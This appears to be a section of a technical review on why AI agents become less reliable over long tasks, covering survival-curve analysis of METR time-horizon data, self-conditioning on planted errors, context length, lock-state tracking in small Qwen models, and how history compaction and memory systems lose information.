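Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose their main measure in *MetaAct* with survivorship in mind. The MetaAct system turns lessons from failed runs into code that blocks forbidden actions. The team tested it with DeepSeek-V4-flash in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments. One rule there requires the agent to focus on the thermometer before the object under test, and breaking it can end the episode at once. Without the blocking code, runs often ended within a step or two of this error, and 20 episodes produced only 220 actions. With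 the code, the agents took 625 actions and so had many more chances to err.

The MetaAct study reported the share of episodes with at least one violation, because a rate per action also depends on how long the episodes are. If 14 of 20 episodes contain one violation each, the rate is 6.4% over 220 actions but 2.2% over 625. In the study, the share fell from 70% to 0%. Longer episodes usually raise this share by giving agents more chances to break the rule, so the extra actions can't explain the improvement. The zero is unsurprising, because the code blocks the actions that count as violations. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with a limit of 15 steps per episode, the numbers of actions were similar across conditions and both measures led to the same conclusion.

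The share of episodes with a violation was a sensible measure for ScienceWorld, but it doesn't show when the violations came. A survival curve would have shown that and also handled the unequal episode lengths.

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

Survivorship is also central to the dispute over whether agents become more reliable as a task goes on. METR's data don't record the step at which an agent failed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the data as consisting of 228 software tasks, the time a human expert needs for each, and whether each AI system succeeded on each of several runs. For 29% of the tasks, the human time is an expert's estimate. To apply survival analysis to these data, researchers have to treat success on a 60-minute task as surviving the first 60 minutes of any longer task.

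Ord's constant hazard from 2025 gives the curve

S(t) = 2^(−t / T)

where t is the human time for the task and T is the 50% time horizon. On this curve, an agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks 0.32 times as long as T. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes for 80% success and 59 minutes for 50%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise, and preferred the constant hazard because it was the simplest model.

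Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible curve in January, the Weibull:

S(t) = exp(−(t / λ)^κ)

The Weibull's scale λ sets how long the agent lasts, and its shape κ sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, rises if κ is above 1, and falls if κ is below 1. With κ = 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time t doubles. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies 6% success on four-hour tasks, while κ = 0.6 implies 20%. On fifteen-minute tasks, the constant hazard implies the higher success rate, 84% compared with 74%.

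Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the best models between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. He took this to mean that agents "get better over time", perhaps by overcoming problems as they go. But he warned that task length and difficulty are almost impossible to separate in these data. The Weibull also did not clearly fit better than METR's own curve, since each fit seven models better than the other did. Ord was persuaded in February mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model.

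That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because differences in task difficulty would lower κ for every model. Ord mentioned this mechanism in 2025, noting that people of differing ability could produce a slowly falling human curve even if each person had a constant hazard.

Zhao's proof that such curves can't rule out a rising hazard, mentioned in the opening section, starts from the form of METR's fitted curve:

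S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^β)

where β controls how steeply success falls with length. In Zhao's model, the chance of success on a particular task is exp(−Z(t / s)^k), where s is a constant that sets the time scale. Z measures how difficult the task is for its length and varies from task to task. The exponent k describes the hazard within a task, which rises if k is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. The visible curve is the average over all values of Z. Zhao showed that a curve with a given β can come from any k that is at least as large as β, if Z varies in the right way.

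A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore consistent with a slightly falling hazard (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising one (k = 2). Within this model, only a β above 1 would show the direction, because the hazard must then be rising. The same limit applies to Hamilton's fits, where κ is only a lower bound on k. When Zhao simulated agents with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which would ordinarily be interpreted as a falling hazard.

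Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to distrust a hazard per human minute. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from the systems' results and found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. The simpler explanation is that tasks in this range are about equally hard, whereas a survival analysis would imply that agents almost never fail between minutes 2 and 30.

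Researchers disagree about how much such differences affect the horizons themselves. In a March research note, METR (2026) thought that letting difficulty differ from human time was unlikely to move its estimates outside their margins of error, though it had not explored such models thoroughly. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, distinguished success on a task of average difficulty for its length from success on a randomly chosen task of that length, and found that the 80% horizon differs about tenfold between the two. These views may conflict less than they seem to, because variation in difficulty flattens the success curve around its midpoint, which affects the 80% horizon much more than the 50% one.

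### What repeated runs add

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an average success rate can't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails unpredictably. Running each task twice can reveal the difference. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. If it always solves the same half, both runs will succeed on 50% of the tasks. If it has a 50% chance of solving any task on each run, both runs will succeed on only 25%.

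METR's data are closer to the first case. Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a given system on a given task had the same result 83% of the time. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and human time alone determined the chance of success. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a good deal in difficulty, and a pooled hazard is misleading when they do.

Zhao's contribution was to turn this agreement between runs into an estimate of k. If the chance of success on a task is exp(−Z(t / s)^k) and the runs are independent, the chance that two runs both succeed is the square of this, exp(−2Z(t / s)^k). Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k) would double the exponent in the same way. This holds for every Z, so it also holds for the average over tasks:

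probability that two runs both succeed at length t = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as in a single run at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours, because its second hour is riskier than its first. Suppose both runs succeed on half of one-hour tasks, and a single run succeeds on half of 85-minute tasks. The ratio of the two lengths, 85/60, is about 1.42, or 2^0.5. Since this ratio equals 2^(1/k), k is about 2, which means the hazard rises.

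Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data. No model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1, which would indicate a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals were entirely below 1, which suggests a rising hazard. GPT-5, for instance, had an estimate of 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.30, a model is about as likely to succeed at both of two one-hour tasks as at a single 74-minute task.

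The result was less stable in the newer release. Nine of the ten strongest models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all tasks, but none did when he kept only tasks with measured human times. This is a serious weakness because, as METR (2026) acknowledged in January, most of its longer tasks had estimated times, and a systematic error in those estimates could distort its trends.

The method also assumes that runs of the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. Runs launched together may share a server fault, which makes their results agree more often and the hazard falsely appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, at least an hour apart. All five models in the older release still had intervals below 1, as did three of the five he could test in the newer one. The method further assumes that the spread of Z is the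 same for short and long tasks and that METR's curve has the right shape. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is a reason to doubt the shape.

Even if these assumptions hold, k can be read as a change during the task only if a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a two-hour task. This can't be tested with METR's data, because each task comes in only one length. Without that assumption, a k above 1 may mean only that two-hour tasks are more than twice as hard for an agent as one-hour tasks, perhaps because they involve more complicated code. Zhao concludes that the data fit both readings. His analysis removes the main support for the claim that agents become more reliable as they work, but it doesn't establish that they get worse. The newest models it covers, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than today's best.

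### What an evaluation has to record

A study of when agents fail has to log, for every step, whether the agent had an opportunity to break the rule and whether it did. It also has to record how the episode ended, with separate codes for finishing, giving up, crashing and reaching the step limit. The log should also show whether the agent was told the limit. As Bouke notes, an agent told how many attempts remain may behave differently as they run out, so its hazards under a limit of 50 may not apply under a limit of 500.

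Each task also needs many runs, preferably in separate batches, to compare early and late hazards on the same task. Hard tasks need more runs because fewer reach the late steps without a violation. With a hazard of 10% per step, only about 14 of 100 runs reach step 20, and one or two of those will break the rule at that step. Investigators can pool neighbouring steps or start the agent from a prepared history that already contains the first 19 steps.

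Finally, the same task has to come in several lengths. The archive task could have versions with 50, 100 and 200 files that all start with the same 50 files and the same lock changes. If the agent breaks the rule equally often on those first 50 files in all three versions, the shorter job behaves like the beginning of the longer one, and the hazard on later files can be treated as a continuation of the hazard on the first 50. If the agent does worse on the first 50 files of the longest job, something other than the number of steps completed is responsible, such as the longer list of files in its context.

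METR's data include repeated runs but only one length per task. Bogdanov and colleagues recorded every step, but only for a 20-step task. None of the 102 evaluations in Bouke's audit reported everything needed to estimate how the risk of each ending accumulates over successive attempts.

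## Separating the effects of steps, context length and earlier errors

By step 500 in the archive, an agent has issued more commands than at step 10, its context is longer, and that context probably contains more of its own mistakes. If its accuracy has fallen, any of these could be the cause, and each needs a different fix. Trimming the history shortens the context, but it may leave recent mistakes in place and delete a message about a lock. Correcting the mistakes doesn't shorten the context.

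In ordinary runs, errors also increase the number of steps and the context length, because failed attempts add steps and text. In Wang and colleagues' example, a task that needs twenty operations takes eighty because the agent does badly.

A language model carries only the text in its context from one step to the next, so it can't tire as a person does. Longer runs can still contain more errors because errors accumulate or because the later steps are harder. To show that there is another effect, an experiment has to vary the number of steps, the context length or the earlier errors while holding the other two constant.

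### Planting errors in the history

In the running-total task from the opening section, the model looks up words and adds their numbers. Sinha and colleagues designed it to require accurate execution but no outside knowledge or planning. In the main experiment, each turn added one word and the models answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, were almost perfect on the first turn. But for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy had been a constant 99% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

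To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled what share were wrong. At turn 100, every history had the same number of turns and nearly the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the model was. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier ones. They suggest that it happens because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

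Even with a correct history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1. Sinha and colleagues attribute this decline to context length, but a longer history also contains more turns, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of the number of turns. The decline was smaller in larger models. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still lost accuracy when the history contained errors.

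Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier totals, so they presumably added up the words again. Telling a model to check its previous total was less effective. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

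Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. These results are for 2025 models, and they measure something narrower than the length of an agent's run, because the model gets all the words at once, with no results in between. In principle, a network could add a list in parallel instead of step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2×2 matrices, which are harder to multiply in parallel, and found a similar gap between models with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, the models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

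Newer models still do worse on longer chains in at least one test. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage chains as on short ones. Its score fell much less when it ran in Codex CLI, a coding harness. The stages are events in the scene rather than actions by the agent, and a longer chain needs more code that fits together. Scores could therefore fall without self-conditioning or any harm from a long context.

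Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They judged that it resembled about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, 33% in WebShop, and 20% in GAIA, a test for general assistants. This evidence is only suggestive, since an agent may repeat a failed search because its earlier failures made repetition more likely or because it never generated a better approach.

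### When one part of a step fails

The running-total task gives each turn a single score, but one step can include several jobs that fail for different reasons. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records, one per turn. For each record, the model had to write a running count, add two numbers and report whether the record's code had appeared before. Over 20 runs (8,000 steps), it never got the count wrong. But the risk of a first error in recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

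Part of this rise came from harder steps. Some late records repeated codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can't happen near the start. When the gap was only 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it, so there was no sign of a decline. But it wrongly reported more new codes as duplicates, going from 1 of 3,860 in the first half to 39 of 3,740 in the second. By then it had seen many more codes that it could confuse with a new one, so these steps may also have been harder.

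Self-conditioning doesn't seem to account for the whole rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the risk still rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, although five errors are too few for a firm conclusion.

Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each new record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The block's position may matter more than its length, since it interrupted a regular pattern of records and answers. It made the context at step 100 only 14% longer (6,668 tokens instead of 5,861), and without it the model had counted correctly up to step 400, in a much longer context.

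In another test, Serval inserted a count that was ten too high into the history. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. Each new count was correct relative to the one before, so the model was carrying one error forward rather than showing self-conditioning.

### Shortening the history

Mittal kept the operations the same and changed how they reached the agent. Three of the four task families supply a series of instructions. The agent has to keep several account balances (Ledger), follow one variable through reassignments among distractors (Refchain), or apply edits to a short string (Cipher). In the fourth, ToolQA, it follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link. Mittal ran the first three families in three regimes:

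- In the natural regime, one instruction arrives per turn and the full history stays in context.
- In the compressed regime, the number of turns is the same, but the agent sees a carried-over state and only a recent part of the history.
- In the padded regime, all the instructions arrive in a single turn.

Success fell as the number of operations grew in every regime. Mittal found that each doubling of the number of operations lowered the log odds of success by 0.44 in the natural regime, 0.69 in the compressed one and 0.40 in the padded one. For an agent that completes 90% of two-operation tasks, the natural slope implies 61% success on 32-operation tasks, and the compressed slope implies 36%. Because shortening the context made the decline steeper, Mittal concluded that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the context.

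But the compressed history may also have lacked something the agent needed. If the carried-over state contained a wrong balance, the agent might no longer have been able to correct it from the earlier instructions. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6, tasks that depended on earlier results the harness had removed. On the affected steps, accuracy was 11% with nothing added, 0% with an irrelevant value of the same length, and 100% with the missing result restored. In one 64-step run of another task, the model made 19 errors at steps with a missing input, 26 at steps that reused an earlier wrong result, and none when its inputs were correct.

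This also helps explain why Sinha and colleagues found the opposite of what Mittal found. Gemma3 12B did better on the running total when its context contained only the most recent turns. That task requires only the latest total from earlier turns, so deleting older turns removes old errors without losing needed information. When an agent has to keep several balances, the older turns may contain something it still needs.

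Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, found that whether a model's earlier reasoning helps it can depend on where the harness puts that text. They had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a fixed procedure that turns a text into a 32-character code, through 196 dependent tool calls, carrying four large numbers from call to call. On one provider, 34 runs produced a code, which was correct in 21 of them, and another 71 logged runs, some of them aborted during development, never produced one. Success collapsed when the harness deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. It also collapsed, usually within the first 24 calls, when the harness moved the same reasoning, word for word, into the visible part of the reply. Context length can't explain that second failure, because the amount of text had not changed.

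The padded regime doesn't isolate the number of steps either, because it removes the separate turns but still increases the number of operations and the amount of text together. Mittal had no condition that added harmless text while keeping the number of operations fixed, which would have tested the effect of length directly. The comparison also left out ToolQA, the only family in which the agent chooses its own actions.

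Mittal's agents rarely recovered from errors, so the fall in step accuracy from 0.58 to 0.44, mentioned in the opening section, doesn't show that new errors became more frequent. If errors are permanent, a constant 1.4% risk of a new error at each step would produce the same fall over twenty steps.

The ToolQA results fit a constant step accuracy poorly. Qwen2.5-7B completed all of the two-link chains, 7% of the four-link, 13% of the eight-link and 33% of the sixteen-link ones, but under p^H success can't rise with length. The rise may be chance. The figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs at each length. If so, the model completed one four-link chain and five sixteen-link chains, and a gap that large would appear about one time in six if the true rates were equal. Chance is a less likely explanation for the results of Qwen2.5-72B. It completed 87% of the eight-link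 chains, which would imply 76% of the sixteen-link ones at constant accuracy, but it completed only 13%. Either its accuracy fell along the chain or the longer chains were harder in some other way. None of the nine models is close to today's frontier, so the lengths at which they failed are weak evidence about newer agents.

Averaging over unlike tasks can explain why Mittal's projections are so much higher than the formula gives for an average step accuracy of 0.61. Suppose that 30% of the combinations of model and task have a step accuracy of 0.998, 15% have 0.95, 20% have 0.70 and 35% have 0.08. The average is 0.61. Success over H steps, however, is the average of the separate powers, which is much higher than the power of the average:

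| Steps | 0.61^H | Average over the invented mix | Mittal's projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 41% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 34% | 33% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 31% | 30% |
| 100 | below 0.001% | 25% | 24% |

This explanation is possible but unconfirmed, because Mittal describes the calculation only as applying the geometric law to the mean, and other mixes would fit about as well. If it is right, the projections don't forecast how any particular agent will perform. In the invented mix, the best combinations succeed 82% of the time over 100 steps, while the worst usually fail at the first step.

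### Adding text

Zeng, Huang and He (2026), in *LOCA-bench*, kept the instructions for 15 tasks fixed and enlarged the environment. One task is to collect every final exam from course pages and emails into a spreadsheet, and the number of courses can be small or large. They measured an environment's size by the number of tokens that an agent would have to read to see all the relevant information. At each size, they tested every model on 75 versions of the tasks:

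| Model | Context window | 8K tokens | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

Missing information probably explains some of this decline. When a run exceeded the context window, the harness cut off the oldest text, and Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had to repeat tool calls to recover the lost information. But Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy also fell, from 64% in the smallest environments to 21% in the 128K environments, even though a typical run lost no text. Its runs in the 128K environments averaged about 101,000 tokens, roughly a tenth of its window.

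The larger environments also required more work, even though the task's wording stayed fixed. Most models made more tool calls as the environment grew, up to about 96K tokens, and a longer list of exams has more entries to get right. These extra chances for error would by themselves lower the success rate.

Some failures may not involve any decline. In one run, the agent read the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found none that met the criteria and stopped. Zeng and colleagues think the long output misled it into assuming that it had seen the whole catalogue. But an agent that always reads just one page would succeed in a small shop and fail in a large one without becoming less accurate. Another run is better evidence of lost state, because the agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

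In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025), Chung, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the agent's history without giving it more to do. They split web tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near an airport and then restaurants near "that airport". Between the parts, they inserted records of unrelated tasks until the context reached 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. Success rates fell from 40–50% without the records to under 10% in the worst cases. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 had dropped from 44.4% to 2.7%, while o4-mini, which reasons before it acts, had dropped from 46.2% to 21.2%.

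Besides lengthening the context, the inserted records left the browser on an unrelated website, so the agent had to remember where to return. GPT-4.1 failed to return to the right site in 72% of runs, averaged over all lengths. Agents that failed to return usually continued with the last inserted task, which suggests that the goals in the records distracted them in a way that neutral text might not. In most other failures, agents reached the step limit, often after repeating an action that hadn't worked. Self-conditioning may have contributed to those loops, because each failed attempt stayed in the agent's context.

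### How far the results conflict

Apart from Sinha and colleagues' planted errors, each of these experiments changed something besides its intended cause:

| Experiment | Intended change | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues, planted errors | share of wrong answers in the history | little |
| Serval, irrelevant blocks | amount of irrelevant text | the regular pattern of records and answers |
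| Mittal, compressed regime | length of the history | information available to the agent |
| Zeng and colleagues | amount of information in the environment | number of tool calls and items to get right |
| Chung and colleagues | length of the history | starting website, need for recall, competing goals |

Mittal's result is therefore compatible with the two long-context results. Mittal removed text that the agents may have needed, while Chung and colleagues added text that they didn't need, and both changes can hurt the same agent. In the archive, the agent will do worse if the harness deletes the message about gamma.log, and it may also do worse if the message stays but 100,000 tokens of another job follow it.

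The evidence doesn't support Mittal's broader claim that context length is not a cause. The drops that Zeng and colleagues and Chung and colleagues measured also can't be used to estimate the effect of length alone. The evidence for self-conditioning is better controlled, but it comes from a synthetic task, and the effect disappeared in the Qwen3 models when they reasoned.

An investigator could separate the causes for a particular agent by preparing histories that all lead to the same decision about gamma.log, whose lock has changed exactly once. The histories would cover all eight combinations of 10 or 100 earlier commands, 10,000 or 100,000 tokens, and mistakes in none or a fifth of the commands. Comparing the agent's accuracy across these combinations would show the effect of each cause and whether, for instance, mistakes do more harm in a long context. To avoid changing two things at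 once, the investigator would have to keep the lock message at the same distance from the decision and ensure that the planted mistakes don't change the lock on gamma.log.

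## Working out the current state, keeping notes and summarising the history

When the archive agent has to decide whether to move beta.log, it can work out from its context whether the file is locked by starting from the opening list and applying every later change, or it can rely on a note from an earlier step, such as "beta.log is locked". Recomputing the state takes work at every decision but includes the latest changes. Relying on a note avoids that work, but the note becomes wrong once the lock changes again.

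To recompute the current state, a model must apply each change to the value that the previous one left. A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many of these dependent operations it can perform before it answers. Written reasoning relaxes this limit, because the model can write down an intermediate value and read it back for the next operation. Mouseli and Moayedi cite this theoretical result but treat its practical importance as an open question, which their file-lock study tries to answer.

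### Reasoning at each step and keeping earlier reasoning

The archive example follows their task closely. The original has three log files and a report, which has to be locked at the end. The background job changes a random lock after the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands. An episode has at most eight turns, with one command in each.

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B can both run with reasoning on or off, so Mouseli and Moayedi could vary the reasoning without changing the model. They separately varied how much of the agent's earlier output stayed in context: only the commands, the commands and short replies, or everything including its reasoning. The observations stayed in every condition.

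Qwen3-8B's violation rate per eligible attempt was 22.8% without reasoning and between 1.4% and 2.3% with it, depending on what stayed in context. For Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning lowered the rate from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came from reasoning at the current step. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by another 0.5 points, which could be chance.

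Keeping earlier reasoning in context mattered more in longer episodes. Over sixteen turns with seven lock changes, Qwen3-8B's violation rate was 28.5% without reasoning. With reasoning, it was 4.6% when only the commands stayed in context, 4.8% when the short replies stayed too, and 1.7% when the full reasoning stayed. Most of these rates are higher than in the eight-turn episodes, but the locks also changed more often.

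Earlier reasoning also helped an agent that could not reason at the current step. On 400 saved decisions, earlier reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violations from 5.25 to 1.25 per 100 decisions, and Qwen3.5-9B's from 9.75 to 1.25. Part of the reduction came from doing less, as Qwen3.5-9B made 24 safe moves of log files when it relied on its old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh with only the commands in context.

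### When a note goes out of date

Mouseli and Moayedi tested what happens when a note becomes wrong. For each model, they picked 150 decisions where the agent's last note about a file was still correct. They ran each decision twice, once as it was and once with an announcement that the file's lock had just changed.

In half of these cases, the note listed the file as unlocked and the new change locked it. Without current reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 10 of 75 cases without its notes and in 31 of 75 with them. The announcement was in the model's context both times, so the outdated note roughly tripled the number of unsafe moves. When the note correctly listed the file as locked and nothing had changed since, keeping it reduced unsafe moves from 19 to 3.

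Current reasoning made both models respond more to the change, but Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of 75 cases. In all 21, the same file's lock had also changed earlier in the episode, and the model's reasoning wrongly concluded that the file was unlocked. The model may have mistaken the new announcement for the earlier one. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this by labelling each announcement with the command it followed, as in "Event after command 4". When they reran the test with and without labels, unsafe moves fell from 26 of 75 without them to 13 with them, even though the labels gave no lock values. The labels had no clear effect without reasoning and changed little for Qwen3.5-9B, which often checked the file instead of acting.

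### What the model answers and what it does

Qwen3-8B also tends to give outdated values when asked about a lock directly. Without reasoning, it rated a random locked file as more likely to be locked than a random unlocked one 99% of the time if the environment had displayed both values and neither lock had changed since. If both locks had changed an odd number of times, this fell to 28%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the model tended to give the old value. Reasoning raised the 28% to 77%. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure was 56% with or without reasoning.

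Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B breaks the rule mostly because it fails to apply a known lock value to the command, rather than because it misses lock changes. In those runs, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last displayed value was "locked" and had not changed since, and the model answers questions about the lock almost perfectly in such cases. The drop from 22.8% to about 2% is therefore good evidence that reasoning helps small models follow a rule, but much weaker evidence that it helps them track state. The experiments with a newly changed lock are better evidence for that.

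The content of the reasoning reduces violations, while extra text alone barely does. On saved prompts, Qwen3-8B's own reasoning cut its violation rate from 49% to 6%, while the same number of dots left it at 47%. Mouseli and Moayedi also swapped the reasoning between pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when it had its own reasoning, but it did in 43 of 114 cases when given reasoning from the history in which the file was unlocked. When the reasoning stayed the same, changing the history changed the move in at most two cases, so a wrong conclusion in the reasoning can lead to a wrong move.

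Both models are small and come from the same developer, and the environment has four files. The results show ways tracking can fail, but the failure rates can't be applied to current frontier agents. The full history also stayed in context, which is often impossible in a long job.

### How compaction removes information

Harnesses differ in the details of compaction, but the usual procedure has five stages:

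1. The harness estimates the length of the context and compares it with a threshold. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code starts compaction when the context comes within about 13,000 tokens of its effective limit.
2. The harness may first remove bulky material. Claude Code replaces images with markers, and other harnesses delete old tool results. The model that writes the summary never sees what they remove.
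3. A model writes a summary of the rest, guided by a prompt from the harness.
4. The harness starts a new context with the system prompt (the fixed instructions that precede the conversation), the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep recent messages or reload files.
5. When the context fills again, the model summarizes the previous summary together with the newer steps.

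A fact or rule can disappear at the second or third stage. If the harness doesn't restore it at the fourth, later summaries have nothing to copy it from. A summary can also preserve an outdated value. For example, if it copies gamma.log's unlocked status from the opening list and omits the later change, the agent starts its new context with a wrong note and no evidence against it.

Whether a rule survives compaction therefore depends on where the user puts it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the instruction file in a project's main folder after each compaction. It reloads instructions that apply only to particular folders when it next accesses a matching file. A ban that the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary includes it.

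### Facts the agent can recover

Losing a fact does little harm if the agent can look it up again. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this by showing an agent a fact early in an episode and asking for it later as a choice among ten options. By then, the harness had deleted all but the most recent 24,000 tokens of turns. OpenAI's low-cost GPT-6 Luna answered correctly in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up, and in 15 of 200 when it could not. Claude Haiku 5.5 also answered correctly in all 200 episodes with lookup, but in none without it, because it declined to choose when it lacked the fact. With the full history, both models were correct at least 99% of the time.

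The failures follow from the design, since a model can't report a fact it no longer has. It is more informative that both models noticed the gap and filled it whenever they could. They might not do so if the summary contained a wrong value instead of a gap. *CliffCompaction* (2026), which proposes a compaction method for coding agents, warns that a mostly correct summary leads the model to assume it has everything and stop returning to the original files. In the archive, an agent whose summary omits gamma.log's lock may run "stat" before moving the file, but it has less reason to do so if the summary lists the file as unlocked.

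Asking GPT-6 Luna to write down anything it wanted to carry forward raised its success on the unrecoverable fact to only 28.5%. With both notes and summaries, it succeeded in 43% of episodes when the environment had displayed the fact, and in 92% when it had worked the fact out from clues. The notes or summary still contained the fact in 38.5% of the first group of episodes and 92% of the second. The model may treat a value it has worked out as a result worth keeping, and a displayed value as a passing detail.

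In coding tasks, an agent can usually recover a lot of information after its history is summarised, because its work stays on disk. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three demanding benchmarks. The threshold had no measurable effect on the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On PaperBench, where agents try to reproduce machine-learning papers, the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 at thresholds of 260,000 tokens and above.

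Removing history without a summary can do far more damage. In *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), Llama-3.1-70B completed 56.7% of runs in the household simulation ALFWorld with its full history, but only 22.0% when the harness kept just the system prompt and the four most recent messages. The harness deleted earlier actions and observations along with the agent's plan, so the 34.7-point fall doesn't isolate the effect of losing the plan. The agent completed 20.7% of runs when the harness also kept the plan, and 24.7% when it was reminded of the plan. It evidently needed something else from the deleted history, such as which rooms it had already searched. Mehta and Datta give no margins of error because they did not keep the results for individual tasks, and the model is old.

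Summaries seem to preserve more of what an agent needs than simple deletion does. Lencevicius also ran Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the player must discover the rules. Replacing deletion with summaries raised the average score from 9 to 63 out of 100. But each condition had only one counted run per game, and two runs of one game under the same condition differed by 40 points.

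### Memory across many sessions

Some agents store information outside the context and retrieve it when they need it. This avoids relying on a single summary, but the memory system still has to select what to store and what to retrieve. *AMA-Bench* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests this selection with 2,496 questions about records of agents working on six kinds of task, including web navigation, coding and games. Some questions are about a state that changed during the run. GPT-5.2 answered 72.26% of all the questions correctly, and many dedicated memory systems did worse than a model that had the record in its context. The systems tended to lose exact details when they compressed the record, or to retrieve passages that resembled the question but lacked the answer. The benchmark tests memory but not rule-following, because the model answers questions about a finished run and doesn't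 have to act on its answers.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, followed ten memory systems over 50 simulated sessions, about 122,000 tokens in total. By "aging" they mean that an agent becomes less reliable as its stored information changes, even though the model's weights stay the same. They measured separately whether facts disappeared from memory, whether similar entries crowded out facts that were still there, and whether the agent gave an old value after a fact had changed. These are the results for three of the systems with GPT-6 Luna:

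| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Outdated answers about changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the raw history and retrieves similar passages | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Repeatedly rewrites a memory of limited size | 97% | 17 points | 4% |
| Lets the model manage its own notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% |

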